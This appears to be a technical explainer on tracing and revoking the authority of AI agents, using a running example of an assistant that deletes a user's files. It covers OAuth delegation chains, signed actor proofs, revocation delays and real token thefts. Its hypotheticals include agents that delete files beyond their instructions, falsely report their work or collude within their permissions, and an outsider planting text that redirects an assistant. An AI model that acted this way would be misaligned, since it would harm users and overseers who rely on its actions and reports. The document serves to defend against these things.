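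A stolen bearer token produces the most misleading record, because every field can be genuine even when a thief sent the request, as after thefts like the one at Salesloft Drift. The firm can still use the token ID to find every request made with that token and look for an unfamiliar network address. Kasselman and colleagues recommend logging the token's identifier or a hash instead of the full token, so that nobody can steal usable tokens from the log.

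Tying the token to a key makes such a theft harder. But neither the key nor the workload identifier helps when an outsider plants text that causes the real assistant to delete the files. The log then correctly identifies the program, but the outsider's part appears only in the conversation and the documents the assistant read.

### The program that acted and the party responsible

Identifying the program doesn't establish who is responsible for it. *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (Reece, 2026) defines an agent's principal as the human, or other ultimately accountable entity, on whose behalf it acts. This definition treats the party an agent acts for and the party accountable for it as the same, though they can differ. The assistant acted on Maria's behalf, but its developer, the MCP server's operator or the firm may be responsible for the deletions.

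Finding the party behind an agent is hardest when the agent comes from outside and doesn't identify itself. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) addresses this case, in which the affected service can see only the agent's actions and the model vendor can see only the account and its calls to the model. Under the proposed protocol, an authority such as the police or a platform's abuse team places distinctive text where the agent will read it and pass it to the model. The authority sends the vendor the same text and a narrow time window, and the vendor searches its logs for the matching call to find the account.

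This could work even if the agent has no token, but the agent must still be running and must pass the text to the model. It wouldn't work if the operator runs the model on private machines, since there would be no vendor to ask. It also identifies only an account holder, who may have built the agent badly, lost control of it or let someone else use it. Responsibility would still depend on which of these happened.

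Within a firm, it is better to settle responsibilities before anything goes wrong. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends assigning operational accountability in advance to roles such as system owners and access approvers, so that it doesn't depend entirely on finding one decisive actor afterwards. At Maria's firm, one person could be responsible for the assistant's scopes and another for approving model updates. The firm would then know who had to explain the deletions, even if it never found out exactly why the assistant made them.

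For this to work, the firm needs a register that links each agent identifier to its owner, its configuration and the dates when either changed. If the register listed only the current owner, an investigator who checked it a year later could find the name of someone who took over the assistant after Maria's files had gone.

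## Delegation chains: authority passed through several agents and services

The deletions become harder to trace if Maria's assistant delegated them. Suppose it handed the folder to a clean-up agent from another vendor. The clean-up agent called the MCP server, which called the storage service. Authority has passed from Maria through three programs, and the storage service deals directly with only the last of them.

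### Where a name can disappear

In the best case, each program exchanges the token it received for a new one before it calls the next program:

1. The assistant obtains a token addressed to the clean-up agent. The token identifies Maria as the user and the assistant as the actor.
2. The clean-up agent exchanges this for a token addressed to the MCP server. The clean-up agent is now the current actor, and the assistant is an earlier one.
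3. The MCP server exchanges that token for one that the storage service accepts, and becomes the current actor.

Various shortcuts would also get the files deleted, but each would remove someone from the next log:

| Shortcut | Who is missing from the next log |
|---|---|
| The assistant gives the clean-up agent its own token for the MCP server | The clean-up agent |
| The clean-up agent exchanges the token without sending an actor token | The clean-up agent, and possibly the assistant |
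| The clean-up agent uses its own account at the MCP server | Maria and the assistant |
| The MCP server uses a shared account at the storage service | Maria and both agents |
| An authorisation server keeps only the newest actor | Every earlier actor |

The case in the last row can arise even if all three programs work correctly. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) points out that RFC 8693, the token exchange standard, has no common rules for building, extending or preserving the list of earlier actors.

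### Reading a nested actor claim

If nothing got lost, the token that reaches the storage service would look like this when decoded:

```
{
  "iss": "login.storage.example",
  "sub": "u-4821",
  "aud": "api.storage.example",
  "act": {
    "sub": "mcp-files",
    "act": {
      "sub": "agent-cleanup",
      "act": { "sub": "agent-folder-tidy" }
    }
  },
  "scope": "files:write",
  "exp": 1796134200
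}
```

The outermost actor is the most recent one, here the MCP server, which is making the request. Its authority passed from Maria to the assistant, then to the clean-up agent, and then to the server. The storage service isn't in the chain because a party normally joins only when it makes a request to the next one.

RFC 8693 limits access decisions to a token's top-level claims and its current actor, which here is the MCP server. The two agents listed in this token are therefore informational only. If Maria's firm banned the clean-up agent after the incident, the storage service couldn't enforce the ban by searching the nested claims. The MCP server could, because the clean-up agent is the current actor in the token it receives, but if it didn't check, the standard provides no later check.

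Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0*, point out that the authorisation server writes the chain alone, without proof from any of the agents in it. An attacker who took over that server could list an agent in the chain that had nothing to do with the task, and the token's signature would still be valid.

### Signatures for each step

Several drafts are meant to make the chain more reliable. If the vendor of the clean-up agent denied that its agent was involved, Maria's firm would have somewhat different evidence under each draft.

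McGuinness' actor profile, which separates the user, the client and the actor, mainly makes chains readable. It pairs each actor's name with the authority that assigned it, so that agents called "cleanup" at two companies can be told apart. It adds no separate signature for each step, so the firm's only evidence of the chain would be what the issuing server put in the token.

A companion draft, *OAuth Actor Receipts for Delegation Provenance* (McGuinness, 2026), adds signed receipts. When an authorisation server adds an actor, it signs a short statement that identifies the user and the new actor and includes a hash of the previous receipt. The hash stops a later server from altering or reordering the receipts it inherits. The storage company could then check the firm's signature on the earlier steps instead of trusting only the server that issued the final token. Receipts add little when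 one authorisation server handles every step, because the same server signs both the chain and the receipts. They also don't prove which scope or audience applied at an earlier step.

The agent's own signature would be stronger evidence against the vendor. *OAuth Actor-Signed Hop Proofs* (McGuinness, 2026) has the agent that joins the chain sign a statement about its participation before the authorisation server issues the token. The statement includes the service for which the agent accepts a token, and the authorisation server may not issue one for anything wider. The statement doesn't cover scopes or individual actions, so the clean-up agent would have signed that it was going to use the file server for Maria, but not that it was going to delete anything.

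To check such a signature, the storage company needs the agent's public key from a trustworthy source. That source must be independent of the authorisation server under suspicion, because a dishonest server could supply a false key along with a false signature. Maintaining keys for every agent is a considerable burden, as there are usually many more agents than authorisation servers. Proofs and receipts also make requests larger. McGuinness estimates 400 to 800 bytes for each proof and about the same for each receipt, so five steps with both would add between 4,000 and 8,000 bytes to every request.

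Liu and colleagues want a signature from the party that hands over the task. Their delegation_chain claim is a list with one record per handover. Each record identifies both parties and gives the time and, optionally, the scope, a detailed policy and a readable summary of the work. The authorisation server must sign each record, and the delegating agent should sign it too. These signatures would make it hard for the assistant's vendor to deny that the assistant passed on the task, but the clean-up agent's vendor could still deny that its agent accepted it. Each handover must keep the same permissions or narrow them. A record can also refer to Maria's original consent, but this helps only if somebody has kept the record of that consent.

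Prasad and colleagues concentrate on keeping the chain intact and controlling who sees it. Their draft gives the whole workflow one identifier that stays the same across tokens. A firm then chooses whether to disclose the full chain, a selection of actors, or only the current actor. For each option, it also chooses whether to rely on the authorisation server's assertion ("declared") or to require signatures from the actors ("verified"), giving six profiles. With full disclosure, the storage service could apply a rule about earlier actors, such as the ban on the clean-up agent.

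In the verified profiles, the authorisation server stores the actors' signatures, and the token contains only a cryptographic summary. This keeps tokens small, but McGuinness points out that nobody can check the signatures later unless the server has kept them. A receiving party can also sign an optional acknowledgement that it accepted responsibility for a request, which would be useful in a dispute with the vendor.

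### Crossing from one company to another

The firm and the storage company each run their own authorisation server, and neither accepts the other's access tokens. *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains* (Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues, 2026) describes the same kind of exchange that the ID-JAG uses. The MCP server gets a signed grant from the firm's authorisation server and exchanges it for an access token at the storage company's. In the draft's example, the grant lasts 60 seconds.

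Both authorisation servers may add, change or remove claims, which the draft calls claims transcription. One reason is that the two companies may know the same person by different identifiers, such as "johndoe@a.example" and "doe.john@b.example". Another is privacy, as when a bank wants to send a payment company a customer's transaction limit but not her account type.

Maria's identity will probably be passed on, because the storage company's server must refuse a grant if it can't identify the user. No similar rule protects the agents' identities. The draft treats information about other services in the path as optional and doesn't define a format for transcribed claims. Its sample grant, when decoded, contains the user, the two authorisation servers and two times, but no actor. A firm could follow the draft exactly and still send the storage company a grant that leaves out both of Maria's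 agents.

Transaction tokens do a related job inside a single organisation. One request to a large company may pass through many internal services. DeCock (2026), in *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL*, describes these tokens as short-lived, signed records of who started the transaction, for what purpose and with what parameters. Every internal service can then work from the same information. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) is an extension for agents that uses the existing token type. The IETF's April copy has separate fields for the agent that acts and for the person or system that started it. The second field may be absent if the agent works on its own.

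A transaction token shouldn't leave the organisation, since it can reveal how the internal systems fit together. DeCock reports on a draft that connects transaction tokens to identity chaining. In that draft, the authorisation server reads the full internal token, removes whatever the partner doesn't need and issues a grant containing the rest.

### Which proposals are close to becoming standards

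The two that carry identity from service to service are well ahead of those that add evidence about each agent:

| Proposal | What it adds | Latest version | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity chaining | A way to carry the user's identity between companies | 19 July 2026 | Working-group draft, approved as a Proposed Standard |
| Transaction tokens | Shared context for services inside one organisation | 30 July 2026 | Working-group draft, not yet submitted for approval in August |
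| Actor profile | A common format for actor claims | 30 April 2026 | Individual draft, past its expiry date of 1 November |
| Actor receipts | An authorisation server's signature for each step | July 2026 | Individual draft |
| Actor-signed proofs | An agent's own signature for each step | 4 July 2026 | Individual draft, expires 5 January 2027 |
| delegation_chain claim | Limits for each handover, and the delegating agent's signature | 6 June 2026 | Individual draft, expires 8 December 2026 |
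| Actor-chain profiles | Rules for preserving, hiding and proving the chain | 15 June 2026 | Individual draft, expires 17 December 2026 |

Identity chaining was in the queue for final editing in August 2026, according to Schwenkschuster and colleagues' status page. The IETF's approval notice lists implementations by Keycloak, Okta, Auth0 and Ping Identity, among others. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) had reached working group consensus by then, with a target of December for sending the draft to the IETF's steering group.

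The individual drafts have no such backing. According to the IETF's minutes of the OAuth group's June meeting, one of the group's chairs gave existing working-group documents priority over all the new proposals on agents, and wanted to see people willing to implement a draft before the group spent time on it. The group does intend to work on the problem, since a draft of its new charter lists delegation to agents across several organisations. For now, a firm that wants signed chains must get every vendor in the chain to support the same unfinished draft.

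### Narrowing a token without its issuer

In all these designs, the assistant must go back to an authorisation server to get a narrower token for the clean-up agent. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) proposes the Agent Identity Protocol, which lets a token's holder narrow it without going back to the server. Several unrelated proposals use the same name.

For tasks with more than one step, AIP uses Biscuit, an existing token format made of signed blocks. Anyone who holds the token can add a block, but nobody can alter or widen the earlier ones. In Maria's case it would work like this:

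1. The firm's system signs the initial block. It allows the tools for listing, moving and deleting files, and sets an expiry time and a maximum number of handovers.
2. The assistant adds a block for the clean-up agent. The block allows only listing and moving, and gives a reason such as "archive the old drafts". The assistant signs it with its own key.
3. The clean-up agent sends the token with its call to the MCP server.
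4. The MCP server fetches the firm's public key, checks every signature and tests the requested action against all the blocks. It would refuse a deletion, because the assistant's block doesn't allow one.
5. When the work is finished, the clean-up agent may add a completion block with a hash of the result, the cost and the status of any verification.

An assistant that hands out many small jobs could therefore give each helper only the tools it needs, without waiting for a server. But the assistant keeps its own wider token and could still delete the files itself. The issuer also gets no notice of the handover, which makes the authority harder to withdraw later. AIP mostly relies on tokens that expire within an hour.

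The completion block ties the result to the chain of authority. If someone later produces a list of forty moved files, the firm can compute its hash and check that it is the list the agent reported. But the agent could have reported something false, since by default it signs its own account. Prakash also describes stronger, optional versions in which the delegating agent or an outside party checks the result and signs too. The agent adds the block after the MCP server has answered, so the server's copy of the token won't contain it, and somebody has to collect and keep the finished version.

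Tokens were quick to verify in Prakash's speed tests. Verifying a simple token took 0.049 milliseconds in one implementation and 0.189 in another. Each handover added 340 to 380 bytes, and a token with five handovers took less than a millisecond to verify. In ten runs of a task in which one agent delegated to another, both using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model, the protocol added an average of 2.35 milliseconds to a total of about 2.7 seconds. All the tests ran on one computer, so the figures exclude network delays, but the protocol's overhead is unlikely to be the obstacle.

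The security test is less informative than its perfect score suggests. Prakash tried six kinds of attack 100 times each, and AIP rejected all 600. Ordinary signed JWTs stopped four of the six kinds. They missed exceeding the permitted number of handovers and leaving the reason blank, which break rules that AIP introduces and ordinary JWTs don't have. The result therefore confirms that the software enforces its own rules. A dishonest agent could still satisfy the rule about reasons by writing "file work". Prakash didn't test AIP against a working OAuth 2.1 system. The paper also wrongly argues that token exchange leaves no record of the original chain, since nested actor claims can hold one if the authorisation server keeps them.

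### Would a complete, signed chain be enough?

If all these drafts became standards and the storage service received a full chain, signed at every step, the firm would know that the clean-up agent took part and which vendor to ask about it. That would be a clear improvement on a log entry that reads "mcp-files". But the chain wouldn't necessarily show why the files disappeared or who was to blame.

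If the assistant asked the clean-up agent to archive the drafts and the agent, through dishonesty or error, asked the MCP server to delete them, every signature in the chain would still be genuine. The OAuth chain drafts leave out what one agent asked another to do, except for the optional policy and summary in the delegation_chain claim. Prasad and colleagues explicitly exclude the safety of the request's content, and McGuinness warns that a signature proves participation but not intent.

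An early draft that DeCock describes would limit an intermediary's ability to misrepresent a request. When the MCP server receives a request to delete files, it can refuse and send back a signed description of the operation. The agents pass this description unchanged to the client, which presents it to the authorisation server, and the appropriate person approves or refuses. The resulting token covers only that operation. The clean-up agent couldn't describe a deletion to Maria as archiving, because the MCP server wrote the description.

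A dishonest authorisation server can't forge an agent's signature, but it can leave the signatures out, and a service that accepts tokens without them has no protection. The server can also reuse a genuine proof from one token in another for the same user, agent and service until the proof expires. McGuinness recommends combining proofs with receipts to prevent this, but the combination fails if the agent and the server collude.

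A missing participant is harder to detect than a false one. If the MCP server uses a shared account at the storage service, the chain stops there. If the assistant lets the clean-up agent use its token, the clean-up agent never appears in the chain. The receipts draft has a field in which an issuer can declare the receipts complete, but this means only that every actor listed in the token has a receipt. The issuer can therefore declare them complete even when an agent is missing from the token.

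The chain would leave out some participants even if everyone followed the rules. Suppose the clean-up agent asked a third agent which drafts were obsolete and got a wrong answer. The third agent never called the MCP server, so it needed no token for it and wouldn't appear in any chain, although its mistake caused the loss.

A full chain can also reveal too much. The storage company would learn which agents Maria's firm uses, which vendors supply them and how the firm's internal services connect. McGuinness warns that receipts may contain identifiers for the agents' keys, which a recipient could use to track the same agent across many requests, and advises leaving them out by default. Identity chaining and the partial-disclosure profiles let a firm hide most of the chain from outsiders, but the outsider's log is then a much weaker record on its own. A workflow identifier that both companies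 log would be a sensible compromise. It reveals little by itself but lets an investigator match the two logs, if the firm has kept its log and is willing to share it.

The delegation chain is least useful when several permitted actions together cause harm. Suppose the assistant splits the job between an agent that can move files anywhere in the project but not delete them, and another that can delete files only in the temporary folder. The first agent moves forty drafts into the temporary folder because they look unfinished, and a minute later the second empties it. Each agent stayed within its narrow permissions and has a complete chain back to Maria, but neither chain includes the other agent.

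AIP's budgets have the same weakness. Each budget limits a single token, not total spending across tokens, so an agent with 50 cents to spend could give ten helpers 50 cents each. Prakash leaves the surrounding software to add up the spending, and says the protocol doesn't protect against agents that collude within their permissions.

The drafts do little to connect such branches. Liu and colleagues cover only chains without branches, and Prasad and colleagues represent branches in separate tokens and leave auditors to fit them together. To reconstruct what happened to the draft files, Maria's firm would need a correctly ordered record of both agents' file operations, as well as the assistant's plan for dividing the work. In *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026) therefore want audit systems to link delegation with the user's intent,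 the authorisation and what the agents actually did.

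## Expiry and token revocation

Before the firm works out who deleted the files, it has to stop the assistant from deleting more. It has several ways to do this. They sound alike, but each ends something different:

| Step | What ends | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry | One token, at a time set when it was issued | Access, if the client has a refresh token |
| Token revocation | One token, before its expiry time | Other tokens from the same approval, and the revoked token itself at services that don't look it up |
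| Deleting the grant | The record of Maria's approval and the refresh tokens based on it | Access tokens already issued |
| Disabling an account | Maria's ability to log in | Tokens the assistant already has, and any account of its own |
| Closing a session | One login, for instance in a browser | Refresh tokens that work without a login |

A button labelled "disconnect" could do any of these except the first, so an administrator should find out which before an emergency.

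### What the revocation standard requires

Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu (2013), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation*, define the standard request for cancelling a token early. The document is also known as RFC 7009. It works like this:

1. The client sends the token to a revocation address at the authorisation server, along with its own credentials if it has any.
2. The server checks that it issued the token to this client, and refuses the request if it didn't.
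3. The server invalidates the token and, depending on its policy, related tokens and the grant.
4. The server replies with the status code 200.

An authorisation server that implements the standard MUST support revoking refresh tokens and SHOULD support revoking access tokens. If it supports both, revoking a refresh token SHOULD also invalidate every access token from the same grant. Revoking an access token MAY also revoke the refresh token, so a client that revokes only its access token may still be able to use the refresh token to get another.

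A 200 reply to a revocation request is weak evidence that anything changed, because the server also sends it for a token that was already invalid. If the reply is a 503 (service unavailable), the client must assume that the token still exists.

The standard mainly lets cooperative clients revoke tokens they no longer need, for instance when a user logs out or uninstalls an application. Only the client that received a token can ask to revoke it, so Maria's firm can't use this request if the assistant's software doesn't cooperate. An administrator has to use the authorisation server's own controls, which the standard allows for but doesn't specify. Lodderstedt and colleagues note that the specification isn't generally meant as a defence against token theft. The Model Context Protocol's security requirements for authorisation don't add a revocation rule.

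### Why a revoked token may still work

An MCP server that checks signed tokens without contacting the authorisation server keeps accepting a revoked token until it expires. Lodderstedt and colleagues explain that revoking such tokens immediately requires communication between the two servers, for which no standard existed when they wrote.

Suppose that the assistant makes 20 calls a minute and that the firm withdraws its access at 14:10:

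| Arrangement | Latest accepted call | Calls after 14:10 |
|---|---|---|
| One-hour token issued at 14:00 | 15:00 | 50 minutes × 20 = up to 1,000 |
| Five-minute token issued at 14:08 | 14:13 | 3 minutes × 20 = up to 60 |
| Token lookup, with replies stored for 30 seconds | 14:10:30 | 0.5 minutes × 20 = up to 10 |

The figure of 60 assumes that the firm has also cancelled the refresh token. If it hasn't, the assistant gets a new access token at 14:13 and keeps making calls. A five-minute token issued later, just before 14:10, would last until almost 14:15 and allow about 100 calls. If the MCP server tolerates a two-minute difference between clocks, either signed token could allow up to 40 more calls.

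Cutting off an agent faster requires more traffic. An agent that runs all day needs 24 one-hour tokens or 288 five-minute ones. An MCP server that looks up the agent's token every 30 seconds sends 2,880 requests a day, and one that looks it up at every call sends 28,800 if the agent makes that many calls. Five-minute tokens therefore give most of the benefit of faster cut-off for a small part of the traffic. An operator could also check tokens locally for reads and look them up only before deletions, which limits the extra requests to the calls that can do the most damage.

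### The delay before anyone acts

The time for which an unwanted agent keeps its access has four parts:

```
total delay = detection + decision + propagation + remaining acceptance
```

Detection is the time until somebody notices the problem. Decision is the time from then until somebody with the right authority orders the withdrawal. Propagation is the time the order takes to reach every server that has to apply it. Remaining acceptance is how long services still accept a token after that.

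In Maria's case, the files disappeared at 14:05 and the firm acted at 14:10, so detection and decision took five minutes. If propagation is instant, the total time from the deletion until the token stops working is 55 minutes with the one-hour token, 8 minutes with the five-minute token and 5.5 minutes with the lookup. Moving from one-hour to five-minute tokens saves 47 minutes, and adding the lookup saves another 2.5, which the firm could also gain by noticing the problem sooner. None of these arrangements would have protected the forty files, because an assistant that makes 20 calls a minute deletes them in two minutes.

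Propagation delays can also extend how long access continues after revocation. A large authorisation server runs on many machines, and Lodderstedt and colleagues warn that some may have received the revocation while others haven't. If this lasts one minute, the assistant could reach an outdated machine just before 14:11, refresh there and get a token that works until almost 14:16. Access could therefore continue for up to the propagation time plus a full token lifetime, enough for about 120 calls.

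Large providers acknowledge such delays. According to Google's developer documentation, a revocation may take some time to have full effect, but no figure is given. Microsoft's continuous access evaluation lets its services reject a token soon after an event such as an account being disabled. The event is documented as taking up to 15 minutes to reach those services, which would allow 300 calls in this example. Tokens under this scheme can last up to 28 hours, because the services no longer depend on expiry to end access. If an event never arrived, a token could stay usable for much longer than an ordinary one-hour token.

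### Ways to shorten the delay

| Method | What it shortens | Who has to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Token lookup | Remaining acceptance | The resource server, which has to ask, and the authorisation server, which has to answer |
| Refresh-token rotation | Detection of a stolen refresh token | The authorisation server, and the genuine client, which has to keep refreshing |
| Sender-bound tokens | No part of the delay, but a copied token is useless without its key | The client, the authorisation server and the resource server |
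| Shared security signals | Propagation between companies | The sender and every receiver |
| Global Token Revocation | Propagation from an identity provider to other companies' authorisation servers | Each of those authorisation servers |

**Token lookup.** The lookup that Richer defines in RFC 7662 is the most direct remedy, because the authorisation server must check for revocation before it reports a token as active. A resource server must not store a reply past the token's expiry time, and Richer suggests that highly sensitive services store none at all. The resource server must authenticate itself to use the lookup, so an MCP server run by another company needs credentials at the firm's authorisation server. If the authorisation server is down, the MCP server's operator must either refuse every call, which stops all the agents, or accept tokens unchecked, which would let someone with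 a revoked token back in.

Refresh-token rotation, in which the authorisation server replaces the refresh token at every use, can sometimes reveal a theft. If a thief copies the assistant's refresh token and uses it first, the server detects the reuse when the assistant later sends the same token. It can't tell which of the two is the thief, so it cancels the newer refresh token as well, and Maria has to approve the connection again. This exposes the theft only if both parties refresh. If Maria's laptop is off for a week, the thief can keep refreshing all week. Rotation also doesn't stop the genuine assistant from misbehaving.

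Two standards define sender-bound tokens, which are tied to a cryptographic key. With DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession, RFC 9449), the client signs a short statement of each request's address, method and time. With mutual TLS (RFC 8705), the client proves that it has the key when it opens the encrypted connection. Neither standard stops Maria's assistant from using its token after the firm withdraws its access, because the assistant has its key legitimately.

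Okta says that open standards, including DPoP, help revocations in its products spread "instantly across SaaS ecosystems", in less than a second. DPoP doesn't transmit revocations, so any such speed must come from the shared signals that Okta also mentions, and it depends on how quickly each outside service reacts.

**Shared security signals.** The OpenID Foundation approved the Shared Signals Framework (SSF) and the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) as final specifications in September 2025. SSF defines how one company sends signed security events to another, and CAEP defines events such as the end of a session or a change of credentials. If Maria's firm sent the storage company a "session revoked" event at 14:10, that company could stop accepting her tokens long before they expired. An acknowledgement shows only that the event arrived. The receiver decides how to respond, so a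 firm that wants a guaranteed response time has to agree one by contract.

**Global Token Revocation**, an Internet-Draft by Aaron Parecki, lets an identity provider or a security tool send another company's authorisation server a single request that identifies a user. The server must then revoke all of that user's refresh tokens and require a new login before it issues more. It should also invalidate access tokens, but according to the draft this may not be technically possible, so signed tokens may keep working until they expire. The request covers everything that Maria has connected at that company, so using it to stop one assistant would also disconnect her other applications there. It might not cover an agent that works under its own account.

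### The Salesloft Drift theft

In August 2025, thieves used stolen OAuth tokens to copy data from customers of Salesforce, which hosts sales and customer records. The tokens belonged to Drift, a chat product owned by the company Salesloft, which customers had connected to their Salesforce accounts. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, investigated it for Google. The dates show how little of the delay came from the tokens themselves:

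| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March to June 2025 | Intruders have access to Salesloft's GitHub account |
| 8 to 18 August | They use stolen tokens to export data from Salesforce customers |
| 9 August | They use tokens for another product, Drift Email, to read a few Google Workspace mailboxes |
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke all active access and refresh tokens for Drift |
| 28 August | Google's investigators confirm the Drift Email theft, and Google revokes those tokens |
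| 28 August | Salesforce disables the Drift connection at 04:09 UTC, and all other Salesloft connections later that day |
| 7 September | Salesforce restores the Salesloft connections, except for Drift |

The GitHub row comes from Salesloft's account of the investigation, as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*. According to that account, the intruders then moved into Drift's cloud environment and took the customers' tokens from there. The Salesforce entries for 28 August and 7 September come from Salesforce's *Security Advisory* (2025).

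Kolhe (2026), an Okta employee, reports in the article *AI Security* that more than 700 organisations were exposed. Neither Google's report nor Salesforce's advisory gives a total, and the advisory refers to "a small number of customers", so the figure is less certain than the dates.

Twelve days passed between the first known misuse and the revocation. Maria's assistant would make 345,600 calls in that time, so the remaining life of an access token hardly matters by comparison. Nearly all the delay came from detecting the misuse and deciding how to respond. Microsoft (2026) explains that such misuse is hard to detect because the thieves work through approved applications, so their activity often looks the same as that of a legitimate integration and doesn't trigger the usual login alerts.

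The revocation of 20 August was also incomplete. It covered the connection to Salesforce but not the tokens the thieves had taken for Google mailboxes, and their use of those tokens was confirmed only 19 days after it happened. Each service that a vendor connects to issues its own tokens, so somebody has to revoke them at each one.

Revoking the tokens didn't stop customers from issuing new ones, either. Drift's notice, which IT Brew (2025) quotes, asked administrators to re-authenticate their Salesforce connection, which would have given Drift new tokens while its systems were still being investigated. Salesforce disabled the connection itself eight days later, describing this as a precaution. A firm that revokes a compromised vendor's tokens should probably block new approvals for that vendor at the same time.

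Kolhe presents the theft as a case of credentials that outlived their purpose. That may be true of some of the stolen tokens, but the request to reconnect suggests that many customers were still using Drift, and cancelling unused tokens wouldn't have protected them. Sender-bound tokens might have, if Drift had kept its keys in hardware that prevented copying. If the keys had been in the same cloud environment as the tokens, the thieves could have taken both.

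### Later thefts of the same kind

Microsoft describes similar campaigns in November 2025, through applications from the software company Gainsight, and in June 2026, through the market intelligence service Klue. In the Klue case, faster detection allowed the tokens to be deactivated sooner. The security company Huntress (2026), one of the victims, reports that the intruders entered Klue's systems on 11 June and added code that collected customers' OAuth tokens. Klue noticed unusual activity the next day, deactivated all its customers' tokens and alerted them on 13 June.

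This was much quicker than the twelve days in the Drift case, but the thieves still had time to copy data from many companies. Datadog Security Labs' *Detecting The Klue Supply Chain Attack In Salesforce Instances* (2026) confirms that automated queries had begun before the alert. The security vendor Aviatrix reports that the copying lasted 24 hours, with bursts of nearly a thousand queries in 15 minutes. According to its *Security Advisory* (2026), Salesforce disabled the Klue connection on 17 June. Klue had deactivated the tokens several days earlier.

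Huntress advised other victims to consider ending all active sessions at the affected services, because removing the integration might not be enough. The *Cybersecurity Alert* from FINRA, which oversees brokers in the United States, also lists revoking tokens and terminating sessions as separate steps. A service may check a token only when it opens a session, in which case revoking the token later does not end the session.

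The intruders apparently got in with a credential that Klue had created to test an integration and never removed after abandoning the idea. This fits Kolhe's argument better than the Drift theft does, because nobody was going to revoke a forgotten credential, but an expiry date would have disabled it automatically. Kolhe cites a figure from the security organisation OWASP that credentials stay active for an average of 47 days after they are last needed.

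### Do short lifetimes make revocation unnecessary?

Five-minute tokens cut the calls after 14:10 from 1,000 to 60, so a firm might conclude that it doesn't need revocation. Prakash's delegation protocol, AIP, comes close to doing without revocation, as it relies mostly on tokens that expire within an hour.

Expiry has the advantage of not depending on a message being delivered. If the network fails, a revocation may never reach the MCP server, but the token still expires on time. This helps with deterministic revocation, which guarantees that after a known time no service can accept further actions under the withdrawn authority. Shared signals can be faster on average, but they don't guarantee a latest time.

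However, the argument holds only if the assistant can't get another token, and short lifetimes don't prevent that. Somebody has to cancel the refresh token or delete the grant, and both are forms of withdrawal. An agent that logs in with its own credentials needs no refresh token, so the firm has to disable its registration instead. Lodderstedt and colleagues offer short lifetimes as an alternative to revoking access tokens immediately, but they still require servers to support revoking refresh tokens. The argument therefore only supports doing without access-token revocation. In the Drift case, five-minute access tokens wouldn't have ended the theft if the thieves could use the refresh tokens.

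Relying on expiry also requires every service to check the expiry time at every call. Work can continue after the token expires if a service keeps a session open, has already queued the work, or has passed the authority on to another program.

The assumption that a few more minutes of access do little harm is the hardest to defend. It is reasonable for an agent that reads a calendar, but not for one that can delete files at 20 calls a minute. It is even less reasonable when thieves have access, since at the speed reported in the Klue case they could send more than 300 queries in five minutes. In the Drift theft, a single query could request up to 10,000 customer support cases, so even the ten calls that a stored lookup allows could expose a lot of data.

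Shortening token lifetimes further, to 30 seconds, would leave the assistant at most about ten calls after a withdrawal, the same as with the stored lookup. But the assistant would need 2,880 new tokens a day, as many requests as the lookup takes, so there would be no saving in traffic. It would also stop within 30 seconds whenever the authorisation server was unavailable.

For Maria's firm, combining the two methods would work better than using either alone. The firm could issue five-minute tokens, cancel the refresh token and the grant as soon as it decides to withdraw access, and have the MCP server look up the token before every deletion without caching the result. If the cancellation takes effect at once, that server would refuse any deletion requested after 14:10, and all other calls would stop by 14:15, plus any clock difference the server allows.

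## Ending authority that has already been passed on or used

Even this combination stops only the assistant's own calls. By 14:10 the assistant may have handed part of its authority to another program, or used it to schedule work for later. Suppose that the other vendor's clean-up agent is also at work:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:08 | The clean-up agent exchanges the token it received from the assistant for a new one, valid for an hour |
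| 14:09 | The assistant schedules a job at the storage service that will empty the temporary folder at 18:00 |
| 14:10 | The firm revokes the assistant's tokens and shuts the assistant down |
| 15:08 | The clean-up agent's token expires |
| 18:00 | The storage service empties the temporary folder |

The firm has withdrawn the assistant's access correctly, yet files can go on disappearing for almost four hours.

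### Tokens made from other tokens

The token exchange standard, RFC 8693, describes an exchange as a one-time event that creates no "tight linkage" between the old token and the new one. It says that passing a revocation on to the new token may be desirable, but whether this happens depends on the deployment. In the example, the clean-up agent's token works until eight minutes after the assistant's token would have expired if nobody had revoked it. The authorisation server can also issue a refresh token with the exchange, for clients that need access after the original credential has stopped working. The clean-up agent could then continue indefinitely.

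An authorisation server that issued both tokens could record the connection between them and cancel them together. This is harder between companies, because the storage company's server issues tokens that the firm's server never sees. A similar problem arises when an agent is offline during the revocation, because it may later present a stored grant that derives from the revoked one (Zhu and Wang, 2026, *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*).

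*Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) describes two remedies. One is to make every token expire after about five minutes, so that agents have to refresh it. The other is to put a reference to the parent token in each derived token, so that a service can follow the references back to the original grant and check every step. The firm could then revoke any branch of the delegation. However, longer chains take longer to check. If each check took 20 milliseconds, a chain of four tokens would add 80 milliseconds to every call.

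Short token lifetimes can also add up along a chain. If a server hasn't received notice of a revocation, an agent can exchange a five-minute token there just before it expires and get a new one that lasts another five minutes. With two such exchanges, access could last almost fifteen minutes instead of five.

### Work that no longer needs a token

The 18:00 job is a different problem. The storage service checked the assistant's authority at 14:09, accepted the job and put it in its own queue, so it may never check a token again. Webhooks, automatic retries and reservations can outlive a token in the same way.

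The Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* describes an extension that gives MCP a standard way to start long-running work. A server can answer a tool call with a task handle instead of a result, and the client asks for the result later. The Agentic AI Foundation cites video conversion and database migration as work that takes too long for an ordinary call. The server must store the task durably before it returns the handle, so shutting down the assistant doesn't remove the task.

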